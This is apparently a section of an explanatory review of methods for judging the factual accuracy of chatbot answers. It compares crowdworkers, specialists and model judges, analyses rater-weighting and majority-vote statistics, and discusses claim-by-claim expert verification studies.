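The experts also had the advantage of knowing the guidelines well and being able to discuss difficult cases. Of the verdicts that changed during discussion, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because the other expert had noticed something the first had missed. The crowdworkers did not discuss their verdicts, and a majority vote would have overruled anyone who was alone in noticing an error.

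### A model judge with a search engine

Raters in the consistency experiment had everything they needed on the page, but a rater judging whether a chatbot's answer is true usually has to find the evidence first. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues designed an automatic checker for this, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). It splits an answer into separate facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, removes irrelevant ones, and has a language model decide whether web search results support the rest.

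Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that Wei's team found SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators. Any such result depends on how a referee settled disagreements between the checker and the annotators. A referee who relies on the same search results as the checker may repeat its mistakes, and one who reads the checker's reasoning first may be persuaded by it. To be independent, the referee should find evidence separately and not know which verdict came from the checker.

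Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each question, then added false statements to one of them by hand, so they didn't need a referee to decide which was more accurate. A judge was correct if it preferred the unaltered answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o did so with two prompts, before and after the researchers added a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. It also shows the result for three non-expert annotators.

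| Judge | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Non-expert people, ties excluded | 76.8% | – |

The short prompt only asked which text was better, while the detailed one gave fuller instructions and told the model to write its own answer first. The detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score by 15 percentage points, almost as much as the fact-checking tool did. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did no better when asked about accuracy separately. GPT-4o probably benefited more from clearer instructions because it had already learned many of the relevant facts in training.

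The 18-point gain with the tool can't be attributed to search alone, because the tool also splits answers into facts and has a model weigh the results before making a final choice. Either step might help without any web pages. The bottom right of the GPT-4o results also doesn't show what search adds to a good prompt, because the system uses the detailed prompt only when it decides that no tool is needed. When it uses the tool, it makes the decision with a separate prompt. The scores of 81% and 80% come from the same runs of the tool, so they should be close. Findeis and colleagues didn't test a judge that followed the detailed instructions while reading search results.

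The human figure also needs adjusting before it is compared with the models' scores, because the 76.8% leaves out ties, which were about 18% of the annotators' verdicts. With half credit for each tie, the annotators would score about 72% (0.82 × 76.8 + 0.18 × 50 ≈ 72), and the model with the tool would lead by eight or nine points instead of about four.

The comparison is still between a model that had a search tool and people who, the researchers acknowledge, may have been short of time. People benefit from evidence too, as Si and colleagues' crowdworkers did from Wikipedia paragraphs. A fairer test of the raters themselves would give people the same list of facts and search results as the model.

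GPT-4o mini may have made mistakes in either answer before the researchers planted more, so a judge who penalised a real error in the supposedly clean answer would lose credit. The tool's verdicts also depend on a model's reading of web pages, with no separate check that the pages are accurate.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

A search engine may not be enough when the question calls for professional judgement. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answered each one. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer in each diet pair, ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health, and GPT-4 judged both sets. In a follow-up, ten lay users from Prolific compared the same answers in each field. The table shows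 how often raters agreed on which answer was better overall.

| Raters compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

In both fields, GPT-4's judgments agreed more with those of lay users than with those of specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. The results are consistent with that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

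Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the lay users by four. GPT-4's overall figures are all multiples of 4%, as they would be if the researchers had counted matches out of 25 questions. If so, each of these changes was a single question. The difference between lay users and specialists is four questions in dietetics and five in mental health, which is suggestive but could be partly chance. The paper reports a much stronger statistical result (p < 0.0001), perhaps because the researchers counted each person's choices separately, although choices about the same 25 pairs aren't independent.

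The study also doesn't report how often lay users and specialists agreed with each other. If its figures compare GPT-4 with each group's majority choice, GPT-4 differed from lay users on five of the 25 dietetics questions and from specialists on nine. The two groups would then have agreed on 21 questions if all five were among the nine, but on only 11 if none were. Each group's rate of agreement with GPT-4 isn't enough to determine which total is closer to the truth.

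The specialists also answered narrower questions, some of them about accuracy. GPT-4 agreed with the specialists on accuracy 56% of the time in dietetics, or 67% when prompted to act as an expert, and 80% of the time in mental health with either prompt. Each pair of answers had only two of these narrower questions, and the questions were spread over five topics, so each percentage is based on about ten judgements, too few to show that models judge accuracy better in one field than the other.

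The written explanations help explain why the judges differed. Specialists pointed out misleading claims about carbohydrates and objected when an answer suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and praised details already in the answer. It also tended to rate longer, fuller answers as clearer, while the specialists often wanted something short enough for a client to follow. The judges therefore disagreed about both the facts and what makes advice useful, and an overall choice combines the two.

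The specialists and lay users saw the same questions and answers, but their tasks differed. The specialists gave reasons for their choices and answered the narrower questions, while lay users in the follow-up only chose which answer was better overall. Having to explain their choices may have made the specialists read more carefully, regardless of their training.

### The same written rules for every rater

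Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, went further in keeping instructions the same. They chose 14 classification tasks from published political science studies, such as deciding whether a speech presented climate change as a security threat. For each task they wrote one codebook of definitions and labelling rules, which 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and three human coders applied to the same texts. The tasks required raters to read closely and apply rules, but not to judge whether a statement was true.

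The crowdworkers judged 20 texts per task. On those texts, the models' average alpha with the three coders was 0.329 and the crowd's was 0.199. The models agreed with the coders more than the crowd did in 11 of the 14 tasks. These figures measure agreement with three particular people, so they don't show that the models were correct more often. The coders were the researchers themselves, all doctoral students in political science, who did no practice coding and didn't discuss difficult texts. Six of the alphas among the coders, measured on larger samples, were between 0.3 and 0.45.

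The groups had the same instructions but worked under different conditions. The researchers wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording may have suited models. The coders had also helped write the codebooks, so they knew the rules better than anyone else. A typical crowdworker finished the survey, including 20 texts and background questions, in 12.8 minutes, which allows less than 40 seconds per text.

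The study also tested whether clearer instructions improved agreement. For a task on whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote a second codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. They randomly assigned 10 crowdworkers to the old codebook and 12 to the new one, and both groups labeled the same 20 texts. The chance that two workers would label a text differently was 42% with the old codebook and 29% with the new one. Alpha was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one.

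With the new codebook, the crowd's agreement with the coders rose from 60.3% to 65.8%, but that increase could easily be chance (p = 0.167). The better instructions clearly made the workers more consistent, but more evidence is needed to show that they also made them more accurate. The coders' own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though this is a less clean test because they had written the new rules and already seen the texts.

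The workers' backgrounds seemed to matter little. Those who knew more about politics, followed the news or had a degree agreed slightly more with the coders, but these differences were no longer distinguishable from zero after the researchers accounted for each worker's task. With only 10 to 13 workers per task, the study could have missed a modest effect.

The researchers also recruited five political scientists who specialised in the subjects of two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy. They judged the same 20 texts that the crowdworkers had seen for their task. The models had mostly agreed on half of these texts and disagreed on the rest. The table shows how often two raters gave the same label.

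| Raters compared | Texts models agreed on | Texts that divided models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 93% | 60% |
| Specialists with the coders | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with models | 90% | 56% |
| Specialists with crowdworkers | 68% | 66% |

On the easier texts, the doctoral students and the models matched the specialists about nine times in ten, despite having no specialist training. Crowdworkers matched them only about two-thirds of the time. Lack of subject knowledge therefore probably does not explain most of the crowd's errors on these texts. Haste or careless use of the codebook is a more plausible explanation.

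On the harder texts, the specialists often disagreed with each other, and no group matched their answers much more than half the time. The crowd came closest, but each task had only ten such texts, so its lead is weak evidence of a real difference. For texts like these, replacing crowdworkers with specialists would do little to reduce disagreement unless someone first clarified the rules.

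## When crowds match professionals

Crowdworkers did badly in most of the comparisons so far, but those studies usually combined only a few verdicts on each text. In larger groups, more of the individual mistakes should cancel out. The best evidence for this comes from studies of news that compared averaged lay ratings with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers.

### Headlines and fact-checkers

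Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had picked out, partly because they seemed likely to be misleading. On Mechanical Turk, 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles each, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half of them saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's name. Three freelance fact-checkers researched every article online.

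All three fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time. On a combined score for accuracy, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62, which Allen and colleagues used as the standard for the crowd.

They then averaged the ratings of lay groups of different sizes, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters knew the publisher, the average rating of a group of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, not significantly different from the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62 with each other. Without the publisher's name, a group needed 12 people to reach a similar level. A group of 22 who knew the publisher reached 0.66, which was significantly higher than 0.62.

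This comparison favours the crowd a little. It sets the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only one other, whose score contains more random error. If any two fact-checkers have a correlation of 0.62 and their scores are equally spread out, one fact-checker's correlation with the average of the other two should be

2 × 0.62 / √(2 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 0.69

By this standard, 22 lay people do almost as well as one fact-checker, which is impressive given that they read only a headline and a sentence and did no research.

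Most of the accuracy came from averaging, since individual raters often misjudged headlines. Given one article that the fact-checkers had mostly called true and one that they hadn't, a crowd of 26 scored the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. Raters with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, but a crowd of 26 of only these raters was not significantly better than a mixed crowd of the same size. Selecting them did roughly halve the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers.

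### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less favourable result for crowds. They had members of the public and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular stories, from websites with a record of publishing false news, within 72 hours of publication. A crowd's most common verdict matched the fact-checkers' less than 63% of the time, and 64% of the time when the crowd included only people with high political knowledge. A single fact-checker matched the others 72.8% of the time. The researchers compare their study with Allen's in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021).

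The researchers also trained machine-learning models to combine the crowd's answers. The best two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles. Because these two were picked as the best of several methods, they may do worse on new stories.

The two studies differed in several ways, so it isn't possible to tell which difference mattered most. Some of Allen's articles came from mainstream publishers, and many were months or years old, so the facts had had time to become established. Godel's raters read whole articles instead of headlines. Allen and colleagues also describe most of their headlines as implausible. People can reject an implausible headline using general knowledge, which helps less when a chatbot gets a date or a dose slightly wrong.

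### When more raters help and when they hurt

Suppose five raters judge a claim independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four raters are right. With 25 raters, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

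If the claim is a persuasive error, such as a false statement in confident, fluent prose, each rater might have only a 40% chance of being right. The same formula then gives a majority of five raters a 32% chance of being right. This falls to 15% with 25 raters and about 2% with 101. On such a claim, a clear verdict from 101 raters is much more likely to be wrong than a verdict from five, though a developer might reasonably trust it more.

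Real sets of claims include both claims that most raters judge correctly and persuasive errors that most raters misjudge. If raters are right 70% of the time about three-quarters of the claims and 30% of the time about the rest, their average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of five raters then gets 67% of the claims right, and a vote of 25 gets 74%. Adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 75%, because a large crowd's majority will be wrong about nearly all the persuasive errors.

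In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right.

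Professionals can share errors too. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of 20th-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the majority vote counted that same knowledge many times.

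### Giving the crowd evidence

If raters are more likely to be right when they see evidence, providing it should also make voting more effective. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of providing it in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*. They used 120 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "Pants on Fire" to "True", and gave workers a list of search results for each claim. Half of the 200 workers could open the full web pages, and the other half could open summaries written by Llama 3 8B, a small language model. Five workers from each group judged each claim.

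Individual workers chose PolitiFact's exact rating 31% of the time, whether they read full pages or summaries, compared with 17% for guessing. Taking the most common verdict raised this to 42% with full pages and 38% with summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. In the paper's results, workers with summaries made about 15% more judgements in the same time, which doesn't support the claim of "nearly double" in its conclusion.

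An exact match is a strict test, since it counts answering "False" instead of "Pants on Fire" as a mistake. The paper's detailed counts also show how often workers put a claim in the correct half of the scale.

| PolitiFact's rating | Full pages, one worker | Full pages, majority of five | Summaries, one worker | Summaries, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly False or worse | 59% | 65% | 62% | 68% |
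| Half True or better | 80% | 93% | 78% | 88% |

Voting helped more with true claims than with false ones, much as the formula predicts. For five independent raters as accurate as the full-page group, the formula gives a majority-vote accuracy of 67% on false claims and 94% on true ones. Each row covers only 60 claims, so the close match is partly luck. Even with evidence available, the majority accepted about a third of the false claims. The workers may not have made full use of the evidence, since about 85% opened only one search result per claim.

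### Journalists, scientists and the same articles

A crowd's ratings can agree more closely with those of one kind of expert than another. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had 49 students, mostly from journalism and media schools, and 26 Upwork freelancers rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment. Three journalists and three climate scientists rated the same articles. Credibility is broader than factual accuracy, and each rater could decide what it meant.

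The average rating from 15 students or 15 freelancers correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average, but only about 0.72 with the scientists'. Using 25 raters did not bring the crowd closer to the scientists. At 15 raters, the students' average already correlated at 0.9 with the freelancers', so most of the random error had averaged out. The remaining gap with the scientists mostly reflected a view that the two crowds shared and the scientists didn't.

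The experts' written comments suggest a reason. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, while scientists paid more attention to evidence and accuracy. All three journalists gave a BBC News article five out of five, and one cited the BBC brand. All three scientists gave it a three, and one objected that the word "hothouse" in the headline suggested runaway warming, which cannot happen on Earth. Few readers could have spotted that problem, but most know the BBC's reputation.

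The scientists didn't agree closely with each other either. Each one's correlation with the other two was between 0.62 and 0.72, so the crowd predicted the scientists' ratings about as well as another scientist did. However, this result rests on only three scientists. It also concerns the ranking of whole articles, and a crowd can rank articles well by their publishers while missing false sentences within them. Raters can't use a publisher's reputation to decide which sentence of a chatbot's answer is wrong.

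### Giving better raters more weight

A simple majority vote counts careless and careful raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the correct answers. They designed it for medical records, but researchers now use it widely for crowd work.

The method usually starts by treating the majority verdicts as correct. It uses them to estimate how often each rater accepts true claims and rejects false ones, then recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the raters who seem reliable. The new verdicts give new error rates, and the process repeats until the results settle. In the simplest case, where a rater is right with probability p about both true and false claims, the weight of their vote is

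log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who guesses is right half the time (p = 0.5) and has a weight of zero, while one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2.

Suppose two of five raters are right 90% of the time and the other three click at random. A simple majority vote is right 80% of the time. A method that weights votes by each rater's estimated accuracy is right 90% of the time if its estimates are correct, because it gives the three guessers no weight.

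Weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority can give the most accurate rater less weight when the others share an error. Suppose four lay raters and a specialist judge 100 claims, 20 of which are false but persuasive. The lay raters accept all 20 and the specialist rejects them, but everyone is right about the other 80. Because the method treats the majority's answers as correct, it scores the lay raters as 100% accurate and the specialist as 80% accurate. It then gives the specialist's vote less weight, and repeating the process produces the same wrong answers.

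The method fails here because its assumptions do not hold. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on labelling training data, explains that the model treats raters' mistakes as independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper's limit on the error rate also requires raters to be right more than half the time on average. Another problem, noted in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015), is that the model assumes a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items with the same true answer.

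Dawid and Skene's method can also do worse than a simple majority vote when raters know different subjects. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves this for a case in which one group of workers knows only one type of item and a second group knows only the other. An answer that mixes medicine and law could create the same problem, because a doctor's reliability on the medical claims does little to predict their reliability on the legal ones.

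Known-answer items can help because they measure skill independently of other raters' opinions, but they need to include persuasive errors. Roitero and colleagues gave each worker one clearly true claim and one clearly false one, which is enough to catch someone who isn't reading but not someone who believes a plausible falsehood.

Prelec and colleagues propose another solution for cases where a minority knows better. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania still expect most others to say Philadelphia, as do those who believe Philadelphia is the capital. Philadelphia therefore gets fewer votes than predicted, and the method correctly rejects it. Compared with a majority vote, the method made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14%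 fewer on general-knowledge questions put to Mechanical Turk workers. It can't help if too few raters notice the error.

### Crowds and search-based answers

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) used a related weighting method on text much closer to a chatbot's answer. For each of 65 topics, they collected three answers by people and three by GPT-4o, all about 250 words long and based on search results. Prolific workers made 47,320 judgements, comparing pairs of answers on seven qualities, including coverage, coherence and overall quality.

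At first, the workers agreed poorly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. The researchers estimated each worker's competence and removed roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. The competence estimates depend partly on how well workers agree with each other, so some of this increase would have occurred even if the removed workers had been right.

Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge that neither weighting nor extra raters can help if most workers can't do the task. To check for this, three of the researchers judged 30 pairs that were hard for the crowd to decide. They found no sign of the problem, but they hardly agreed with each other either (alpha 0.03). This suggests that the answers in those pairs were too similar to separate, but it doesn't show whether the crowd was right about the other pairs.

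The paper concludes that crowdsourcing can be reliable for this kind of evaluation, but factual accuracy was not among the seven qualities workers compared. The researchers left it out because it would require comparing each answer with its sources in detail. Workers spent an average of 25 minutes on 15 pairs, or less than two minutes to read each pair and compare the answers on all seven qualities. That may be enough to decide which answer covers more of the topic, but it leaves almost no time to check facts. The workers also preferred bulleted lists to essays and news-style text, so layout may have influenced them as it does voters on public sites.

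### A long technical answer

Allen's headlines suited a crowd well because they were short, raters could reject many of them using general knowledge, and the publisher's name gave a useful clue. PolitiFact's claims were also short, and workers had search results available. A long technical answer, by contrast, contains many claims that most people know nothing about, and raters have to decide which ones to check and find the evidence themselves.

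A developer could split the answer into sentences and provide search results for each. In the earlier example, three of the 20 sentences were false. If the crowd matched the accuracy and speed of Roitero's full-page group, a majority vote of five raters would catch about two of the three errors and wrongly reject about one of the 17 true sentences. The ratings would take nearly four hours of work in total.

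Those rates are probably optimistic for technical material. If each rater had only a 40% chance of recognizing a false sentence, five raters would catch about one of the three errors on average. Twenty-five raters would usually catch none, so adding raters would make the answer look more accurate than it is.

Crowd raters can be more useful when they are asked narrower questions. Few lay raters could say whether a recommended dose is safe for someone with kidney disease, but most could check whether a paragraph from a medical guideline gives the same dose as the answer. An expert would still have to choose the right guideline and check the answer for missing warnings.

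## Checking answers sentence by sentence with doctoral-level specialists

Specialists can check answers themselves instead of choosing sources for lay raters. When giving a whole answer one score, even specialists can pass over a false sentence without deciding whether it is true. Asking them for a verdict on every sentence addresses this problem.

In several evaluations, specialists check long answers claim by claim. Many of these raters have a doctorate or are studying for one, but the evaluations differ in the qualifications they require and in their rules for turning verdicts into a score.

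### Six sentences about grapefruit

Suppose someone takes the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin at bedtime and asks a chatbot whether grapefruit at breakfast is safe. The table shows an invented reply, with the verdicts a careful specialist would give.

| Sentence | Verdict | Smaller claims that are true | Answers the question directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grapefruit contains compounds that block an enzyme in the gut wall. | True | 1 of 1 | No |
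| 2. The enzyme normally breaks down much of each dose of simvastatin, so blocking it lets more of the drug into the blood. | True | 2 of 2 | No |
| 3. Too much simvastatin can cause muscle pain and, in rare cases, serious muscle damage. | True | 2 of 2 | No |
| 4. Researchers discovered the interaction by chance in the 1960s, in a trial that used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of alcohol. | False | 2 of 3 | No |
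| 5. It wears off within a few hours, so grapefruit at breakfast is safe if you take your tablet at bedtime. | False | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| 6. Ordinary sweet oranges do not have this effect, so orange juice is a good substitute. | True | 2 of 2 | No |

The reply is clear and gives reasons, so a lay rater might well score it four or five out of five. But researchers discovered the interaction in the late 1980s, and its effect can last more than a day, so waiting until bedtime to take the tablet doesn't avoid it.

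### From the question to a verdict

The organisers first need someone who knows the subject, here perhaps a clinical pharmacist. The simplest way to match specialists closely to questions is to let them write the questions themselves. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *EXPERTQA*, asked people for questions from their own work and had them judge the answers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used a stricter match for research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist proposed six questions in areas where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident judging.

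Next, the organisers split the answer. Malaviya and colleagues used a program to separate it into sentences, though the program sometimes mishandled lists and tables. Other teams divide sentences into smaller claims. The fourth sentence about grapefruit, for example, makes three: that the discovery was accidental, that it happened in the 1960s, and that the trial used juice to hide the taste of alcohol. Only the date is wrong. Checking smaller claims shows exactly where an error lies but costs more, so Malaviya and colleagues kept to sentences. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also kept to sentences, because programs make mistakes when they break sentences up.

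Anyone who judges whole sentences needs a rule for those that are partly true. In both studies, one false part was enough to make a sentence false. This is strict but reasonable, since a reader who repeats the fourth sentence will repeat the wrong date. It also magnifies false alarms. If a specialist wrongly rejects 5% of true smaller claims, they will reject a true sentence containing three of them

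1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of the time.

The fifth sentence begins with "It", so a rater who sees the sentence alone can't tell what it refers to. The organisers can rewrite it ("The effect of grapefruit on simvastatin wears off...") or show the rater the whole answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a small language model divide answers into claims, replace pronouns and restore missing dates, causes and comparisons. Their annotators also read the full answers, which is simpler but may let the surrounding prose influence the verdict. Extra context did influence some automatic checkers in the same study. LLM-jp-4 accepted 54% of claims when it was given only the claim and a relevant passage, but 93% when it was also given the question and the full answer. Two commercial models changed much less. The study did not test whether full answers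 also swayed people.

The rater then looks for evidence. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked raters to check against the wider literature, not just the cited papers, which can be outdated or disputed. Niwa and colleagues limited evidence to 1,397 approved websites and gave annotators up to ten pages per claim. The limit excluded anonymous blogs and two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict, but some true claims may have had no support on the approved pages.

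Raters also need a way to record doubt. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could mark a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and they chose the last option for 29% of claims. The verdicts applied to a stated date because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

When several annotators judged the same claim, Niwa and colleagues let "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information", so that a majority could not outvote the one person who found a decisive source. They used a majority vote only when some annotators chose "supported" and others chose "refuted". However, this rule also means that one annotator who misreads a page can decide the label.

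### One answer, several scores

The last step is to combine the verdicts on separate claims into a score for the whole answer. Different methods give the grapefruit reply very different scores.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Lay rater's overall score (assumed) | 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| Share of smaller claims that are true | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Share of sentences that are true | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Share of three-sentence passages with no false part | 1 of 2 (50%) |
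| Share of sentences answering the question that are true | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The four percentages describe the same text and the same errors, so a system that scores 75% in one study may not be more accurate than one that scores 50% in another.

How unsettled claims are counted matters just as much. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found 929 of 1,913 claims supported and 250 refuted. The supported share is 49% of all claims but 79% of those with a clear verdict.

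Padding can also inflate a simple share of true claims. If the chatbot added six true sentences about the vitamins in grapefruit, the share would rise from 67% to 83%, but the advice would be just as dangerous. Omissions don't lower the score either if raters judge only the sentences on the page. The reply loses no points for failing to tell the reader to report muscle pain to a doctor or to mention that grapefruit hardly affects some other statins.

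### Labelling the claims that matter

Niwa and colleagues dealt with the padding problem by labelling each claim's importance to the question. A "Main" claim directly answers all or part of the question, a "Sub" claim gives related information, and an "Irrelevant" claim does neither. For a question about the capital of Japan, "It is Tokyo" is Main and "It became the capital in 1869" is Sub. The only Main sentence in the grapefruit reply is the fifth, which is false.

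They applied the labels to answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of the claims, 25% were Main, 65% Sub and 9% Irrelevant, so an unweighted score depends mostly on background material. Main and Sub claims in this set were false about equally often (22% of those with a clear verdict in each group), so weighting by label would not have changed the average much, but it could still change an individual answer's score a lot.

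The labels made more difference when the researchers tested six language models as automatic checkers. All six judged Main claims less accurately than Sub claims, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant for three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy over all claims, at 74.6%, ahead of three models at 74.1%. On Main claims it had the lowest accuracy of those four, at 67.0%, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. A developer who cared most about catching wrong answers to the user's question would have reason to choose GPT-5.1.

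The labels measure how important a claim is to the question, not how much harm an error in it could cause. The warning about muscle damage is only a Sub claim, but an error in it could hurt someone. The labels also don't show what an answer leaves out. To find omissions, a specialist would have to list the points a good answer needs before reading the reply, then check which ones it covers.

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, so Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues instead used importance, along with risk of error, to choose 40 per report for specialists to check. Because the claims were chosen partly for their risk, their error rate will probably be higher than the report's overall rate.

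### Experts judging answers to their own questions

Malaviya and colleagues covered the widest range of subjects, with 2,177 questions in 32 fields from anthropology to visual arts. They recruited 524 people through Prolific, requiring formal education and at least three years' work experience in their field, but not a doctorate. One question asked for the stage of a woman's oesophageal cancer and possible treatments, and another asked whether a court could consider illegally obtained evidence.

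Six systems from 2023, including GPT-4 with and without web search, answered the questions. Of the people who wrote the questions, 92% went on to judge at least one answer. For each sentence, they recorded whether it was relevant, whether every word was correct, whether the cited evidence supported it, and how reliable the source was. They then corrected the sentence if necessary. The average answer had 5.8 sentences and took nearly 14 minutes to judge and correct, or about 2.4 minutes per sentence.

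Experts rated factual accuracy on a five-level scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". They labelled just over half of the sentences definitely correct, and in many fields they labelled more than 85% either definitely or probably correct. The researchers suggest that experts hesitated to choose "definitely correct" because it is hard to be sure in a short time, which is plausible because the experts were told to spend no more than two or three minutes verifying each claim. Even at 85%, many answers would contain an error. If each sentence in a six-sentence answer had an independent 85% chance of being correct, the whole answer would be correct only 38% of the time. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the share of error-free answers would be higher.

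The main weakness of the answers in medicine and law was the evidence they cited. About 35% of medical sentences and 31% of legal ones lacked full support from their citations, and experts did not rate the source as fully reliable for about 51% of medical sentences. A reader who relied on the citations would often be unable to confirm the advice, though a sentence with a poor citation can still be accurate.

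Checking each sentence also revealed a problem that the overall ratings did not show. Experts found 87% to 89% of answers from GPT-4 without web search useful, compared with 73% to 80% for Bing Chat and the systems that searched first. Yet when GPT-4 supplied citations from memory, the linked page had nothing to do with the claim more than 60% of the time. The links often pointed to plausible sites, such as NASA's for astronomy. An expert could find such an answer useful without relying on the links, but they might lead a lay reader to trust it.

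The verdicts are hard to verify because only one expert judged each answer. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed answers to 60 questions each in medicine and engineering, two fields they knew well. For most types of label, they agreed with more than 85% of the experts' judgments. Because they were checking existing labels, this may overstate how often a second expert would reach the same verdict independently. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

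### Gene articles and research reports

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, added a control by mixing machine-written text with human writing. They used PaperQA2, their system for searching scientific papers and answering questions from them, to write articles about 240 human genes that already had Wikipedia pages. Four contracted researchers then graded 375 statements from the PaperQA2 and Wikipedia articles without knowing the source of each statement. The team had removed the original formatting and made the citations look alike.

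A statement could contain several sentences, and it failed if any of them was faulty. The table covers the 340 statements that graders could assess.

| Graders' verdict | PaperQA2 articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The graders judged only whether each statement was correct according to its citations, so a true statement with the wrong citation failed. The researchers later examined the unsupported statements and attributed 10 of PaperQA2's 23 and 16 of Wikipedia's 42 to poor citation. Most of the others were reasoning errors, such as a conclusion that went beyond its source. These made up about 7% of PaperQA2's statements and 15% of Wikipedia's, and this gap is probably closer to the difference in factual accuracy.

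Another experiment in the same paper suggests that raters should look for evidence before they read a system's explanation. FutureHouse used PaperQA2 to find claims in biology papers that other papers contradicted. Experts who could read its reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions it reported. Other experts judged claims from the same passages without the reasoning, and agreed with the system 60% of the time. The reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because the second task also included claims the system had not flagged and required more reading. The researchers ran the second task because they worried that the explanations would sway people, as GPT-3.5's explanations swayed Si and colleagues' crowdworkers.

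Kosmos is a later system that analyses data as well as papers. In *Kosmos*, its developers Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each result or look for support in the literature, without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. This standard is closer to factual accuracy than "correct as cited", although an independent analysis can also be wrong.

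The scientists supported 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the findings. These percentages match 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Still, interpretations usually contain the conclusions readers take from a report, so this may be another case where the most important claims are the least reliable.

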